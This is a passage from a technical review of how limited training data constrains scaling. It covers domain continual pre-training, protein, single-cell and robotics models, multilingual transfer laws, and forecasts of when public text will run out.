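- *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) predicts when a developer who needs several specialised models should stop training them as one.

Forgetting can be severe in a small model. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results for a 99-million-parameter model trained on English, then French, then German. Its final loss on English was 4.70 when the later stages included no earlier text and 4.03 when they included 25 percent. The choice of general text matters too. In *Replay on Demand* (2026), a method that concentrates on the kinds of knowledge most at risk was tested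 on a legal corpus. It reduced forgetting by 43 percent compared with using a fixed 10 percent of general text, at equal progress on the legal text.

Kim and colleagues tested how much more a model can gain from a small domain corpus when the training method is improved. They continued training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, taken from a collection of 73 billion tokens. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks.

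| Further training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 24.3 |
| 4 billion tokens, default settings | 30.6 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches | 34.5 |
| 4 billion tokens, smaller batches and several passes | 35.8 |
| Ensemble of two such models | 38.8 |
| Ensemble of four | 40.4 |
| Ensemble of eight | 40.6 |
| 73 billion tokens, default settings | 39.2 |

Training on the small corpus beat training on the full one only with an ensemble of at least four models, which takes at least four times as much compute to run as a single model. The reported 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency depends on comparing against a full-corpus run left at its default settings. Smaller batches alone added almost 4 points on the small corpus, and they might have helped on the full one too. Strong weight decay, which was important when training from scratch, did not help here.

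### Synthetic text from a domain corpus

When the corpus has only a few million tokens, rewriting it may help more than repeating it, as it did with the 1.3 million tokens of articles in the 2026 megadoc study. That study tested recall of particular articles, so it provides little evidence of how much rewriting can improve a model's broader knowledge of a subject. Rewriting is still worth trying on a corpus this small, because the benefit of early mixing faded in long runs with 3 million tokens of music. Baek and colleagues consider early mixing compatible with synthetic text, but they did not test the two together.

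### Overlap between the domain and the general data

How well these methods work depends largely on how much the general data overlaps with the domain. Greater overlap makes general training more valuable, as the higher D_T after training on other programming languages shows. It also reduces the need to mix in domain data early. Baek and colleagues tested this on English-to-Japanese translation with models of 160 million parameters. Including translations in pre-training lowered the loss by about 2 percent when Japanese made up 10 percent of the general text, and by 5 percent when it made up 0.1 percent.

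Measuring overlap on real corpora is harder. The team tried five standard measures, including word-frequency comparisons and a classifier trained to tell the two corpora apart. All five tracked the benefit closely in the translation experiment, but they gave conflicting results on which of music, proofs and chemistry was closest to the general text. Only the loss of an ordinary model after fine-tuning on each domain ranked the three correctly, and with just three domains that could easily be luck.

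Short training runs are still the most practical measure, because they test what the model can use. Que and colleagues fitted a law to four domains. With that law, a model's initial loss on a domain and how quickly that loss first fell explained 86 percent of the variation in loss on two other domains. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1 percent and 10 percent of the domain corpus, then trying several model sizes on all of it. Comparing the 1 and 10 percent runs shows how much additional domain text would help, and comparing the model sizes shows how much a larger model would help.

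## Measurements in fields and languages with little public data

Most of the measurements so far come from English web text, where researchers simulated scarcity by training on a small sample. Data is actually scarce in biology, robotics and most of the world's languages. A larger model can stop helping there because the corpus is too small, because it is too uniform, or because success at the task depends on something other than low loss. These causes need different remedies, but in all three cases performance levels off as the model grows, so the curve alone doesn't show which remedy is needed.

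### Repeated protein sequences

Proteins are chains built from 20 common amino acids. A protein language model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to predict either the next one or hidden ones. UniRef50, a widely used public training set, keeps one representative of each group of similar proteins and has only about 15 billion tokens.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, trained models with 150 million and 3 billion parameters for about 13 passes over UniRef50. The larger model gave diminishing returns with next-token prediction. With hidden-token prediction, it overfitted severely under all three ways of repeating the data. It had only 5 unique tokens per parameter. In the text experiments by Chai and Xiong, the harm from repetition tracked (R − 1) × N/U, where R is the number of passes, N the number of parameters and U the number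 of unique tokens. This quantity was about 2.4 for the larger protein model and 0.12 for the smaller one.

The masking rate may explain why hidden-token models overfitted more, even though diffusion language models also restore hidden tokens and tolerate hundreds of passes. The protein models had to predict only 15 percent of each sequence, so most of the chain stayed visible and could reveal which protein it was. Diffusion models hide a varying share of each sequence, from none to all of it. Cheng and colleagues also used no dropout, so a better training recipe might have reduced the overfitting.

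To avoid the plateau and the overfitting, they added metagenomic sequences, which come from DNA sampled from the environment instead of from known organisms, and removed sequences that were more than 30 percent similar to others. Training on the enlarged corpus of 939 million sequences and 194 billion tokens avoided both problems and clearly improved predictions for proteins with no detectable match in the older database. The new corpus was both larger and more varied, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Cheng and colleagues also report that the metagenomic database did not affect results on later tasks, so the evidence for its benefit comes from the loss.

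With enough fresh protein sequences, the best split of computation depended on the training objective. For ten times the computation, a next-token model should grow about 4 times and its data 3 times, while a hidden-token model should grow 6 times and its data only 1.7 times. Under the fitted laws, hidden-token prediction still needs more data until the budget reaches about 10^22 operations, at which point the best amount for both is roughly 240 billion tokens. A developer with fewer tokens than that would therefore run out of data at a smaller budget with hidden-token prediction.

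### Larger protein models and mutations

Biologists often use these models to predict whether a mutation will damage a protein. The usual test is ProteinGym, a collection of laboratory experiments that measured the effects of many mutations. The score is a rank correlation, where 1 means the model orders the mutations exactly as the experiment did and 0 means the two orderings are unrelated.

In *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models*, Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson (2025) tested whether more sequences improve these predictions. They compared 14 models of the same design, each trained on a different yearly release of a protein database from 2011 to 2024. The average correlation rose and fell from year to year and never exceeded 0.38. It dropped between 2018 and 2021 even though the database gained a billion sequences. New entries increasingly resembled old ones, so the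 number of sequences overstated how much new information each release contained.

The team concluded that the models had not reached data saturation. This reading is generous, because the curve rises and falls without showing either saturation or steady improvement, and each model came from a single training run. Results did tend to improve with later releases for proteins with many known relatives. For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the correlation rose from about 0.25 to more than 0.6.

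Laboratory measurements helped much more than extra sequences. Spinner and colleagues fitted a simple regression to the models' outputs, using some of the measured mutations and testing it on the rest. The average correlation on the test mutations was 0.52 when the regression used 10 percent of the measurements and about 0.675 when it used 80 percent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the random split let the regression learn about a position in the protein from one mutation and then predict another at the same position.

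*Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models in three protein model families predicted the effects of mutations less well than smaller ones. In ESM-2, the models with 650 million and 3 billion parameters did better than the one with 15 billion. In xTrimoPGLM, the 3-billion-parameter model did better than those with 10 and 100 billion, and in ProGen3, the models with 1 and 3 billion did better than those with 10 and 46 billion. The larger models were still better at their training task, predicting amino acids.

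The decline follows from how researchers turn a model's probabilities into a prediction:

1. At each position, the model gives a probability to the protein's natural amino acid and to each of the 19 alternatives.
2. The score of a mutation is the logarithm of the mutant's probability divided by the natural amino acid's probability. A score near zero suggests a harmless mutation, and a very negative score suggests a damaging one.
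3. A very weak model gives all 20 amino acids similar probabilities, so every score is near zero. A very confident model gives the natural one a probability near 1, so every score is very negative. Neither can separate damaging mutations from harmless ones.

Hou and colleagues compared model predictions with 154 experiments and found that accuracy peaked when the model gave the natural amino acids a typical probability of about 0.3. Near that value, ESM-2 models of all sizes did about equally well, but larger models exceeded it for more proteins. For PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, the 150-million-parameter model's predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with measured cell growth, while the models with 8 million and 15 billion parameters both had correlations below 0.3.

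Memorisation of repeated sequences is unlikely to fully explain the overconfidence, even though ESM-2 made about 45 passes over its data. *Scaling Unlocks Broader Generation and Deeper Functional Understanding of Proteins* reports that the largest ProGen3 model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens drawn from 3.4 billion proteins. At a few hundred amino acids per protein, that means little repetition, yet the largest models still did worse on mutations.

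A mismatch between the loss and the task explains the decline better, because using the same models differently removes it. *From Likelihood to Fitness* averages a model's scores over sequences that have evolved under similar pressures. Without any retraining, this made the largest models the most accurate. Larger ProGen3 models also improved more when the developers adjusted them with laboratory data, and they generated viable proteins from a wider range of families. A developer who looked only at the standard mutation score would have stopped enlarging the model too early.

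### Cells and tissue

Single-cell data records how active each gene is in individual cells. Models usually learn from it by predicting hidden gene readings. *Scaling Laws for Masked-Reconstruction Transformers on Single-Cell Transcriptomics* (2026) reports that, with 200,000 cells and a vocabulary of 512 genes, the loss levelled off at roughly 10 to 20 million parameters. That is at most about 100 million gene readings. On 100 million tokens of text, Xu and colleagues still got a slightly lower loss at 1.4 billion parameters. The comparison is only suggestive, because a gene reading and a token are different units, and Xu and colleagues tuned their training settings for each model size.

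The same study could not isolate the effect of adding more cells. It kept the number of training steps fixed, so models trained on more cells made fewer passes over them, and the loss did not fall steadily as the dataset grew.

Larger studies disagree about why performance levels off. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) summarises the dispute:

- DenAdel and colleagues (2026) trained 400 models on up to 22.2 million cells. Performance levelled off at a fraction of the size of current datasets, and they found no clear scaling law for data.
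- A perturbation-modelling team, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that one biological measure stopped improving at about 1.6 billion parameters, although their largest model had 3.1 billion. They blamed limited variety, since the data covered only about 10,700 distinct combinations of a perturbation and its context. A perturbation is a deliberate change to the cell, such as switching off a gene.
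- Dibaeinia and colleagues (2026) kept the model and the number of cells fixed. Their model predicted a perturbation's effects significantly better when it had learned about that perturbation in more contexts, while the number of cells had only a weak relation to accuracy.

The paper responds to the first result by suggesting that performance may plateau because the model is too small to benefit much from additional cells, even if a larger one would. Image models support this possibility, since the smallest vision transformer tested by Zhai and colleagues gained almost nothing from 100 times as many images. This makes the cause of the plateau ambiguous, but model size doesn't explain why a model family stopped improving at 1.6 billion parameters or why more contexts helped at a fixed model size. For perturbations, limited variety is the better-supported cause of the plateau.

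*CellWorld* (2026) tests this more directly with data that also records where each cell lies in a slice of tissue. It trained models on 25 percent and 5 percent of the dataset, still sampled from many organs and slides. For each subset, it compared training for all 10,000 steps with training for proportionally fewer steps (2,500 and 500). The longer training, which repeated the data more, made models much better at two tasks that depend on a cell's surroundings but hardly improved how well they identified cell types.

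The developers then restricted the data to four slides from two organs. Cell-type accuracy held up again, but both spatial scores fell. This is close to the experiment missing for text, in which only the range of sources changes. It also shows that how much variety a corpus needs depends on the task, even for the same model. The largest CellWorld model did best on all three tasks, so the small-data results do not imply that model size had stopped helping on the full collection.

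### Robots learning from demonstrations

Robot training data is expensive because someone has to record each movement, but researchers can control its variety much more precisely than that of web text. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) used more than 40,000 human demonstrations and 15,000 robot trials to separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from the effect of the number of places and objects in them.

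For each of two tasks, pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, the team collected up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 environments, with a different object in each. They trained models on different numbers of environments and different shares of the demonstrations, then tested every model in new rooms with new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law in the number of environment-object pairs. More demonstrations in the same settings helped only at first:

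| Environment-object pairs | Total demonstrations at the plateau | Demonstrations per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 400 | 50 |
| 16 | 800 | 50 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 50 |

The team then followed this pattern to collect data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. With 32 pairs and 50 demonstrations per pair, the robot succeeded in about 90 percent of trials in unfamiliar rooms. This is some of the strongest evidence in any field that variety matters more than volume, because the researchers changed one while holding the other fixed, then used the result to plan new data collection.

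The robot used an image model pre-trained on a large photograph collection, followed by a network that chose the movements and learned only from demonstrations. Extra parameters helped only in the image model, which had learned from a much larger dataset. On the water-pouring task, enlarging the image model raised the score from 0.66 to 0.81 and then 0.90, while enlarging the movement network gave 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83. Training the image model from scratch on the demonstrations gave a score of only 0.03.

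*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a much larger experiment, which connected robot controllers to vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters. The largest model had a success rate of 87.8 percent with 10 demonstrations, compared with 85.6 percent for the smallest model with 50. The largest model thus used a fifth as many demonstrations but had about 276 times as many parameters. This is worthwhile mainly because someone else has already paid to train the large model. Better general training data, as well as size, may have contributed to the larger model's result.

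Companies have since collected enough robot data to study pre-training on the movements themselves. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes training a 5-billion-parameter model on different fractions of about 20,000 hours of recordings. The model eventually overfitted when trained on 2,500 or 5,000 hours, and more data lowered the held-out error. On the full 20,000 hours, performance also improved steadily as model size increased from 2 billion to 5 billion and 10 billion parameters. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) likewise reports that success rates on real robots kept rising as training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours.

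The largest collection belongs to Generalist AI, a company with an obvious interest in showing that more data helps. Its November 2025 announcement, *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, describes models trained on 270,000 hours of recordings. A 1-billion-parameter model stopped improving early, while models with 6 and 7 billion parameters continued to improve. The company calls the small model's plateau ossification, a term Hernandez and colleagues used for models that adapted poorly after earlier training. A simpler explanation is that the small model lacked the capacity to use so much data. The company's next model, described in *GEN-1*, was trained on half a million hours.

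These industrial results are consistent with the plateau at 50 demonstrations. An extra thousand hours of data from homes and warehouses adds new rooms, objects and tasks, whereas the earlier experiment added demonstrations in the same settings. Generalist AI also says that quality and diversity matter more than volume, but its published comparison only weakly supports this. Prediction errors varied by less than 5 percent across eight training datasets, and the comparison did not vary volume and diversity separately.

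The robot scaling laws are also risky to extrapolate. Both the 2024 study and Generalist AI fitted power laws with no floor, which imply that error can fall towards zero. The 2024 team had only six data points per curve, too few to estimate a floor. Their formula implies that the mouse task would need 1,191 environment-object pairs for a score of 0.99, about 37 times the number they tested. If some errors remain however much data the robot has, the task would need more pairs than that, or the score would be unattainable.

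Prediction error can mislead here as well. The 2024 team found that the error in predicted movements often did not track success on a real robot, so they had human testers score each trial. Xiaomi used prediction error to compare data and model sizes. Generalist AI used real robots to check the effect of more pre-training data, but it also compared model sizes by prediction error.

### Languages with small corpora

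Muennighoff and colleagues noted that 100 million tokens is a realistic amount of text for languages such as Basque or Punjabi after filtering. The smallest corpus in the tuned English experiments by Xu and colleagues was the same size. In those experiments, once a model had more than about 140 million parameters, doubling the text helped more than any increase in model size, however large. Developers of Basque models usually cannot double their text, so the practical question is how much text in other languages can make up for the shortage.

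*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) reports 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, a web corpus covering more than 400 languages. It covers models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters and measures their loss in 48 languages. For models trained on a single language, the scaling curves for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili were nearly parallel, so more parameters and more fresh text brought similar improvements in all six. The curves for Hindi and Swahili bent upwards at large computing budgets, after the models had repeated their text many times. Hindi and Swahili each have less than 0.3 percent as much text as English in MADLAD-400.

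Their scaling law keeps the Chinchilla formula but replaces the data term with effective data from three sources:

D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i·S(D_i) + τ_other·S(D_other)

D_t is the training text in the target language, D_i is the text in each of a few selected languages, and D_other is everything else. Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. The function S discounts repeated text in each source separately, using the effective-data formula from Muennighoff and colleagues. As a result, this law cannot predict that more passes will raise the loss either.

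The team tested the law by holding out the largest models or certain language mixtures from the fit. The table shows the share of variation in loss that each version of the law explained. A negative value means the law did worse than always predicting the average loss. The comparison includes an earlier multilingual law by He and colleagues (2024), which uses the share of text from the target language's family.

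| Law for multilingual training | Largest models | New language blends |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | −0.99 | 0.61 |
| He and colleagues | −0.65 | 0.70 |
| ATLAS, target language only | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| ATLAS, with all other text counted together | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| ATLAS, with selected languages counted separately | 0.89 | 0.82 |

Predicting the performance of larger models requires counting the other languages in the training data. Identifying those languages mainly helps to predict performance on new blends. For models trained on a single language, ATLAS predicted the performance of larger models better than the Chinchilla law did (0.88 versus 0.68), but it was no better at predicting the results of longer training runs.

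### Which languages help one another

To measure transfer, Longpre and colleagues compared a model trained only on the target language with one trained half on the target and half on another language. Both had 2 billion parameters. The transfer score is:

Score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs)/(tokens the single-language model needs)

The single-language model trains on 42 billion tokens. If the bilingual model reaches the same loss after 63 billion, the score is 0.5. Half of those 63 billion tokens are in the target language, so the second language reduces the target text needed from 42 billion tokens to 31.5 billion. A score of 0 means the second language neither helped nor hurt, and a negative score means the bilingual model needed more target text than the single-language model.

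Related languages such as Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, and French for 16. The average pair did worse, with a mean score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Benefits were generally not mutual, as the correlation between the scores in the two directions was −0.11 across all pairs, although scores were more symmetric between closely related languages.

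These scores are a useful first guide to choosing a second language, but the team measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results. The estimates explained 85 percent of the variation. Urdu and Pashto scored badly with every other language. Some of that apparent interference may come from repetition, since a small corpus has to repeat many times to reach 42 billion tokens.

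Adding languages also takes model capacity. In the team's fit for models that divide their training equally among languages, serving four times as many languages without raising the loss requires 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, so each language needs 32 percent less text. A larger model is therefore useful even when no language gains text, because it can hold more languages, and training on each partly helps the others. The formula does not account for repeated text, so the saving is less certain for languages with very little text.

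Starting from an existing multilingual model is the clearest choice for a language with little data. For the 2-billion-parameter models, training from scratch became better only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. With 100 million unique tokens, reaching even the lower figure would take 1,440 passes over the data.

### The reported shortage of Chinese text

Data scarcity is also a concern for Chinese, which has over a billion speakers. Stan (2026) reported in August, in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips*, that Chinese experts increasingly see a lack of high-quality Chinese text as a constraint on the country's AI models. The article cites an estimate by the internet tracker W3Techs that Chinese makes up 1.3 percent of web content, compared with nearly half for English, 6 percent for Spanish and 5 percent for Japanese. Large platforms such as WeChat and Douyin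 do not share their data with outside developers.

The 1.3 percent figure is a poor measure of how much Chinese text is available for training, because W3Techs counts websites rather than tokens. A site with ten pages counts as much as one with ten million. In the ATLAS experiments, Chinese, like English and French, had so much text that training past a single pass took a lot of compute. Chinese developers can also train on English. They more plausibly lack good, accessible text than Chinese text in general.

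*The world faces an AI data crunch* (Jiang, 2026) describes a draft Chinese government plan to build validated datasets by 2028 for fields including scientific research, manufacturing, healthcare and robotics. These datasets could help specialised models even if they add little to the total amount of Chinese text.

### Findings that recur across fields

| Field and test | Training data | Model sizes | Where gains stopped | Most likely cause |
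|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteins, loss | 15 billion tokens, 13 passes | 150 million and 3 billion | Little gain or overfitting at 3 billion | Too little unique data, perhaps also too little variety |
| Proteins, mutation effects | About 20 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens | 8 million to 100 billion | Usually between 650 million and 3 billion | Mismatch between loss and task |
| Single cells, loss | 200,000 cells | Tens of millions | 10 to 20 million | Probably too little data |
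| Single cells, perturbations | About 10,700 perturbation-context combinations | Up to 3.1 billion | 1.6 billion | Too little variety, though disputed |
| Robots, one task | Up to 32 environments | Three sizes of each network | About 50 demonstrations per environment | Too little variety |
| Robots, many tasks | 2,500 to 20,000 hours | 2 to 10 billion | 5 billion overfits at 5,000 hours or less; no limit found at 20,000 | Too little data |
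| Hindi and Swahili, loss | Under 0.3% of the English text | 10 million to 8 billion | After many passes | Repetition |

The most consistent finding across fields is that the benefit of a larger model depends on the amount of data. In proteins and robotics, as in text and images, a large model overfits or levels off on a small dataset and improves again when the dataset grows. The model and dataset sizes at which this happens differ between fields, and some would probably change with better training settings, as they did for text when researchers raised the weight decay.

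The benefit of transfer is nearly as consistent. Models trained on robot demonstrations or small languages perform better when they have first learned from abundant data, and in robotics the benefit grows with the size of the pre-trained model. The evidence that data variety helps is stronger here than for text, because the robotics experiments varied it separately from the amount of data. The value of variety still depends on the task, as the tissue experiments show.

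The assumption that a lower loss means a more useful model transfers least well. It holds reasonably well for language benchmarks, but it failed for mutation effects and was unreliable for robot movements. In those fields, a developer needs to test several model sizes on the actual task before concluding that larger models no longer help.

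## Forecasting the gain from a larger model when data are limited

Suppose a developer has 1 billion unique tokens on one subject and cannot use general text or an existing model. The developer wants to know how much a model with 1.4 billion parameters would improve on one with 300 million. The main approaches disagree:

| Approach | Advice for 1 billion tokens | Reduction in loss from 300 million to 1.4 billion parameters |
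|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Make many passes, which can make the text worth up to 16.4 billion fresh tokens; expect almost nothing from going beyond 1 billion parameters | 0.08 |
| Chai and Xiong, fitted formula | Train 297 million parameters for 5.6 passes | None (the loss rises) |
| Chai and Xiong, direct runs | Train 2 billion parameters or more for about four passes | About 0.08 |
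| Kim and colleagues | Tune weight decay for each size, train the largest affordable model, then average several | 0.10 or more |

The last column is calculated from each team's published results. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues discounts surplus parameters so heavily that a model with 300 million parameters counts as having 214 million, and one with 1.4 billion counts as having only 320 million. Moving from the smaller model to the larger one therefore lowers the model-size term only from 0.60 to 0.52.

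The table has two rows for Chai and Xiong because their fitted formula leaves out models with fewer than 5 training tokens per parameter. Within that limit, the best model size nearly doubles when the text doubles, from 164 million parameters for half a billion tokens to 297 million for 1 billion. But the loss kept falling when they trained larger models. Interpolating between the sizes they trained gives a loss reduction of 0.026 bits per byte, or roughly 0.08 nats per token if a token averages four to five bytes.

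Kim and colleagues measured a reduction of about 0.10 on 200 million tokens. The reduction should be larger on 1 billion tokens, because large models benefit more from extra text. SoftQ, Xu and colleagues' formula in which model size and data interact, gives almost the same reduction at 200 million tokens and about 0.20 when extrapolated to 1 billion.

### Why the forecasts differ

The teams handled overfitting differently. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so their loss starts to rise at a point that, as they note, depends on the training recipe. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted mostly runs whose loss had not risen, so their formula levels off at a ceiling on model size. That ceiling disappeared in the refit by Lovelace and colleagues. Kim and colleagues tuned weight decay for each model size, and their loss then fell as size increased on every corpus they tried, from 200 million to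 1.6 billion tokens.

A developer who can tune weight decay for each model size should therefore expect a reduction of 0.1 to 0.2 in the worked case. Without that tuning, 0.08 is a better guess, and too many passes over the data could eliminate that gain.

Kim and colleagues did not use a corpus of exactly 1 billion tokens, but their fitted curves cover that size. The curves give a lowest loss of about 3.18 with the usual weight decay, 2.96 for a well-regularised single model of unlimited size, and 2.78 for an unlimited ensemble of such models. Once a single model approaches its limit, training several and averaging their predictions could therefore reduce the loss by nearly 0.2 more.

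SoftQ can also be used to estimate when more text would help more than a larger model. A model with 300 million parameters would gain about 0.20 from growing to 1.4 billion, but only 0.09 from a second billion tokens. At 1.4 billion parameters, the second billion tokens would bring 0.14, while unlimited growth in model size would bring 0.11. The gains from the two options are equal at about 1.1 billion parameters. These figures come from applying the formula to corpora 2.5 to 5 times larger than any used to fit it, so they are rougher than the measured 0.10.

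### How general pre-training changes the answer

The worked example applies to fields such as protein sequences, where training on ordinary text helps little. In law or chemistry, a developer can start from an existing general model, so the useful model size depends mostly on the general corpus. Comparing how existing models of several sizes perform in the field is then more informative than fitting a scaling law for training from scratch.

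The best recipe also changes when training starts from a pre-trained model. In the mathematics experiment by Kim and colleagues, strong weight decay no longer helped, but averaging the parameters of separately trained models did, although it had not helped models trained from scratch. Eight models merged this way averaged 41.3 percent on the three benchmarks, compared with 40.6 percent for an ensemble of eight. Merging probably worked because all eight started from the same pre-trained model and stayed similar enough to average. A merged model takes no more compute to run than a single model, so it avoids the main drawback of an ensemble.

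### Steps for a real corpus

1. Count the unique tokens. Remove exact and near copies, then use embeddings to estimate how many of the remaining documents repeat the same content in other words. This gives a high and a low value for U.
2. Measure the overlap with general data. Fine-tune an existing model on 1 percent and 10 percent of the corpus, and train a model of the same size from scratch on the same text. The difference in loss shows how much the general data contributes.
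3. Train small models on several subsets. For a corpus of 1 billion tokens, these could contain 125, 250 and 500 million. Tune weight decay, learning rate and the number of passes for each combination.
4. Include the planned number of unique tokens per parameter. A model with 1.4 billion parameters and 1 billion tokens has about 0.7. So does a model with 175 million parameters and 125 million tokens, and for the same number of passes it needs only a sixty-fourth of the computation.
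5. Hold out the largest model and the largest subset. Fit at least two formulas to the other runs, including one in which model size and data interact, and predict the held-out losses.
6. Report a range. Qin and colleagues resampled their runs 200 times and refitted the law each time to see how far the constants moved. The range should also cover the disagreement between formulas and the error on the held-out runs.

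The error in the fifth step can be large. When Qin and colleagues extrapolated from their two smallest model sizes to models 2 to 20 times larger, the typical error was about 8 percent of the loss, compared with about 5 percent on the runs used in the fit. At a loss of 3, an 8 percent error is 0.24, more than the whole gain forecast in the worked case.

Part of that error probably cancels when a developer subtracts one prediction from another, because both predictions come from the same fit. Qin and colleagues did not report the error in the difference between predictions, so a developer has to measure it on the held-out runs.

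SoftQ made accurate predictions for a corpus a third larger than those in its fit, which suggests that a shorter extrapolation is much safer. The pilot budget is therefore better used on one model a quarter of the planned size than on many models a twentieth of that size.

### What a lower loss is worth

A reduction of 0.1 in loss raises the probability the model assigns to the correct token by about 11 percent, on a geometric average. A reduction of 0.2 raises it by about 22 percent, though users may not notice either improvement.

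In the regularised runs by Kim and colleagues, going from 600 million to 1.4 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.05. Average accuracy on three benchmarks rose from 60.0 to 60.7 percent, but each score had a standard error of 0.7 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. Larger reductions in loss in the same study did clearly improve accuracy. This pattern is good evidence that loss tracks performance on such tests, because the team chose its training methods by loss alone and ran the benchmarks only at the end.

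However, loss and accuracy don't always reach their best values at the same time. In the same project, overfitting began to hurt benchmark accuracy only after about twice as many passes over the data as it took to hurt held-out loss. A developer who stops training at the lowest loss may therefore stop before benchmark accuracy peaks.

Small models also cannot show when a difficult ability will appear. The models that Qin and colleagues trained scored close to chance on mathematics and programming problems, so the team measured prediction error on the correct answers instead of accuracy. That error fell smoothly with the held-out loss. But the probability a model gives the right answer can rise steadily long before the model produces that answer, so the smooth curve does not forecast when the model will start solving the problems. With protein mutations, a lower training loss even went with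 worse predictions. A loss forecast can help a developer decide which models to train, but only tests on the task can show whether the larger one is worth its cost.

### The stock of public text

Developers of general models face the same problem at a much larger scale. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the stock of public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate covers only text good enough for training and already includes the benefit of repetition, which multiplies the stock by 2 to 5, so the unrepeated text would be roughly 60 to 150 trillion tokens.

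The team gave an 80 percent chance that developers would use the whole stock at some point between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how developers choose model sizes. With compute-optimal training, the text would last until 2028. But developers often train smaller, cheaper models on more text. With five times the compute-optimal amount of text per parameter, the stock would last until 2027, and with 100 times, only until 2025.

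The same group has revised these dates before. In 2022, it expected developers to use up high-quality text by 2024. It then raised its estimate of the stock fivefold, after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than books and papers. It raised the estimate again because of evidence that repeating the data a few times does little harm. The next revision could be just as large, since the 90 percent interval spans a factor of ten.

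A simple calculation supports the 2028 date. According to Epoch AI, which published the estimate, the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 operations. If all of that had gone into compute-optimal pre-training, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. If computation keeps growing fivefold a year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold a year and reaches 300 trillion tokens in early 2028.

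### Larger models on all the public text

After developers have used all the available text, they can still train larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues used the Chinchilla law to estimate how much this would help. They found that with 300 trillion tokens, the benefit would level off at about the same improvement as 100 times the computation would bring with unlimited text. The corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues give a factor of about 80.

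The same gain is tiny in terms of loss. A compute-optimal model for 300 trillion tokens has 15 trillion parameters. With the corrected constants, its loss is the sum of a floor of 1.82, 0.013 from the limited model size and 0.011 from the limited data. An infinitely large model trained on the same data would lower the loss by only 0.013, which is less than half the standard error of the floor.

Such a run would also take over 40,000 times as much computation as Chinchilla, so the constants could be badly wrong at that scale. The additive formula probably overstates what a larger model gains from a fixed corpus. On the other hand, an average over all text can hide large improvements on a few difficult passages, and those may matter most for hard tasks. At this scale, the scaling laws are of little use for predicting how capable a larger model would be.

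### Better data and better models

Developers have improved more than the amount of training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better text and how much from better models. For each year, they took a published model recipe and a public corpus. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The corpora ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked from Reddit, to Ultra-FineWeb, which a trained classifier selected from a far larger collection.

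They then trained combinations of recipes and corpora from different years, using up to 10^19 operations. Loss on one fixed text would have favoured the corpora that most resembled it, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7.

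The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, and the sum of their separate effects explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If the factors multiply, the combined saving is about 44-fold over six years, or nearly twofold a year.

The 12.0 mainly measures data quality. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 operations trains a model of about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, which is less text than even the 2019 corpus contains. The experiment therefore shows how much better a developer can choose a few billion tokens, but not what happens when good text runs out. Some of the gain may also come from filters that favour text resembling benchmark questions.

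Patel and Han give two reasons why the split could look different in large models:

- Filtering may matter less. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one may benefit from almost everything. A strict filter would also leave a large model with so little text that it had to make dozens of passes.
- Better models may matter more. Many advances in model design, such as methods that keep training stable, made much larger runs possible. An experiment with small runs gives them no credit for that.

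The first point agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that the best filter became looser as models and training budgets grew. The 12-to-3.7 split is therefore good evidence about small models but not about the largest ones.

A shortage of text is more worrying if better data has driven most of the progress, because the gains from repeatedly selecting from a fixed collection eventually shrink. Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic text can make up for the shortage. They also estimate that today's leading models are trained at up to 100 times the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters. Villalobos and colleagues projected that training at that ratio would use up the public stock of text in 2025.

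### Why progress has continued

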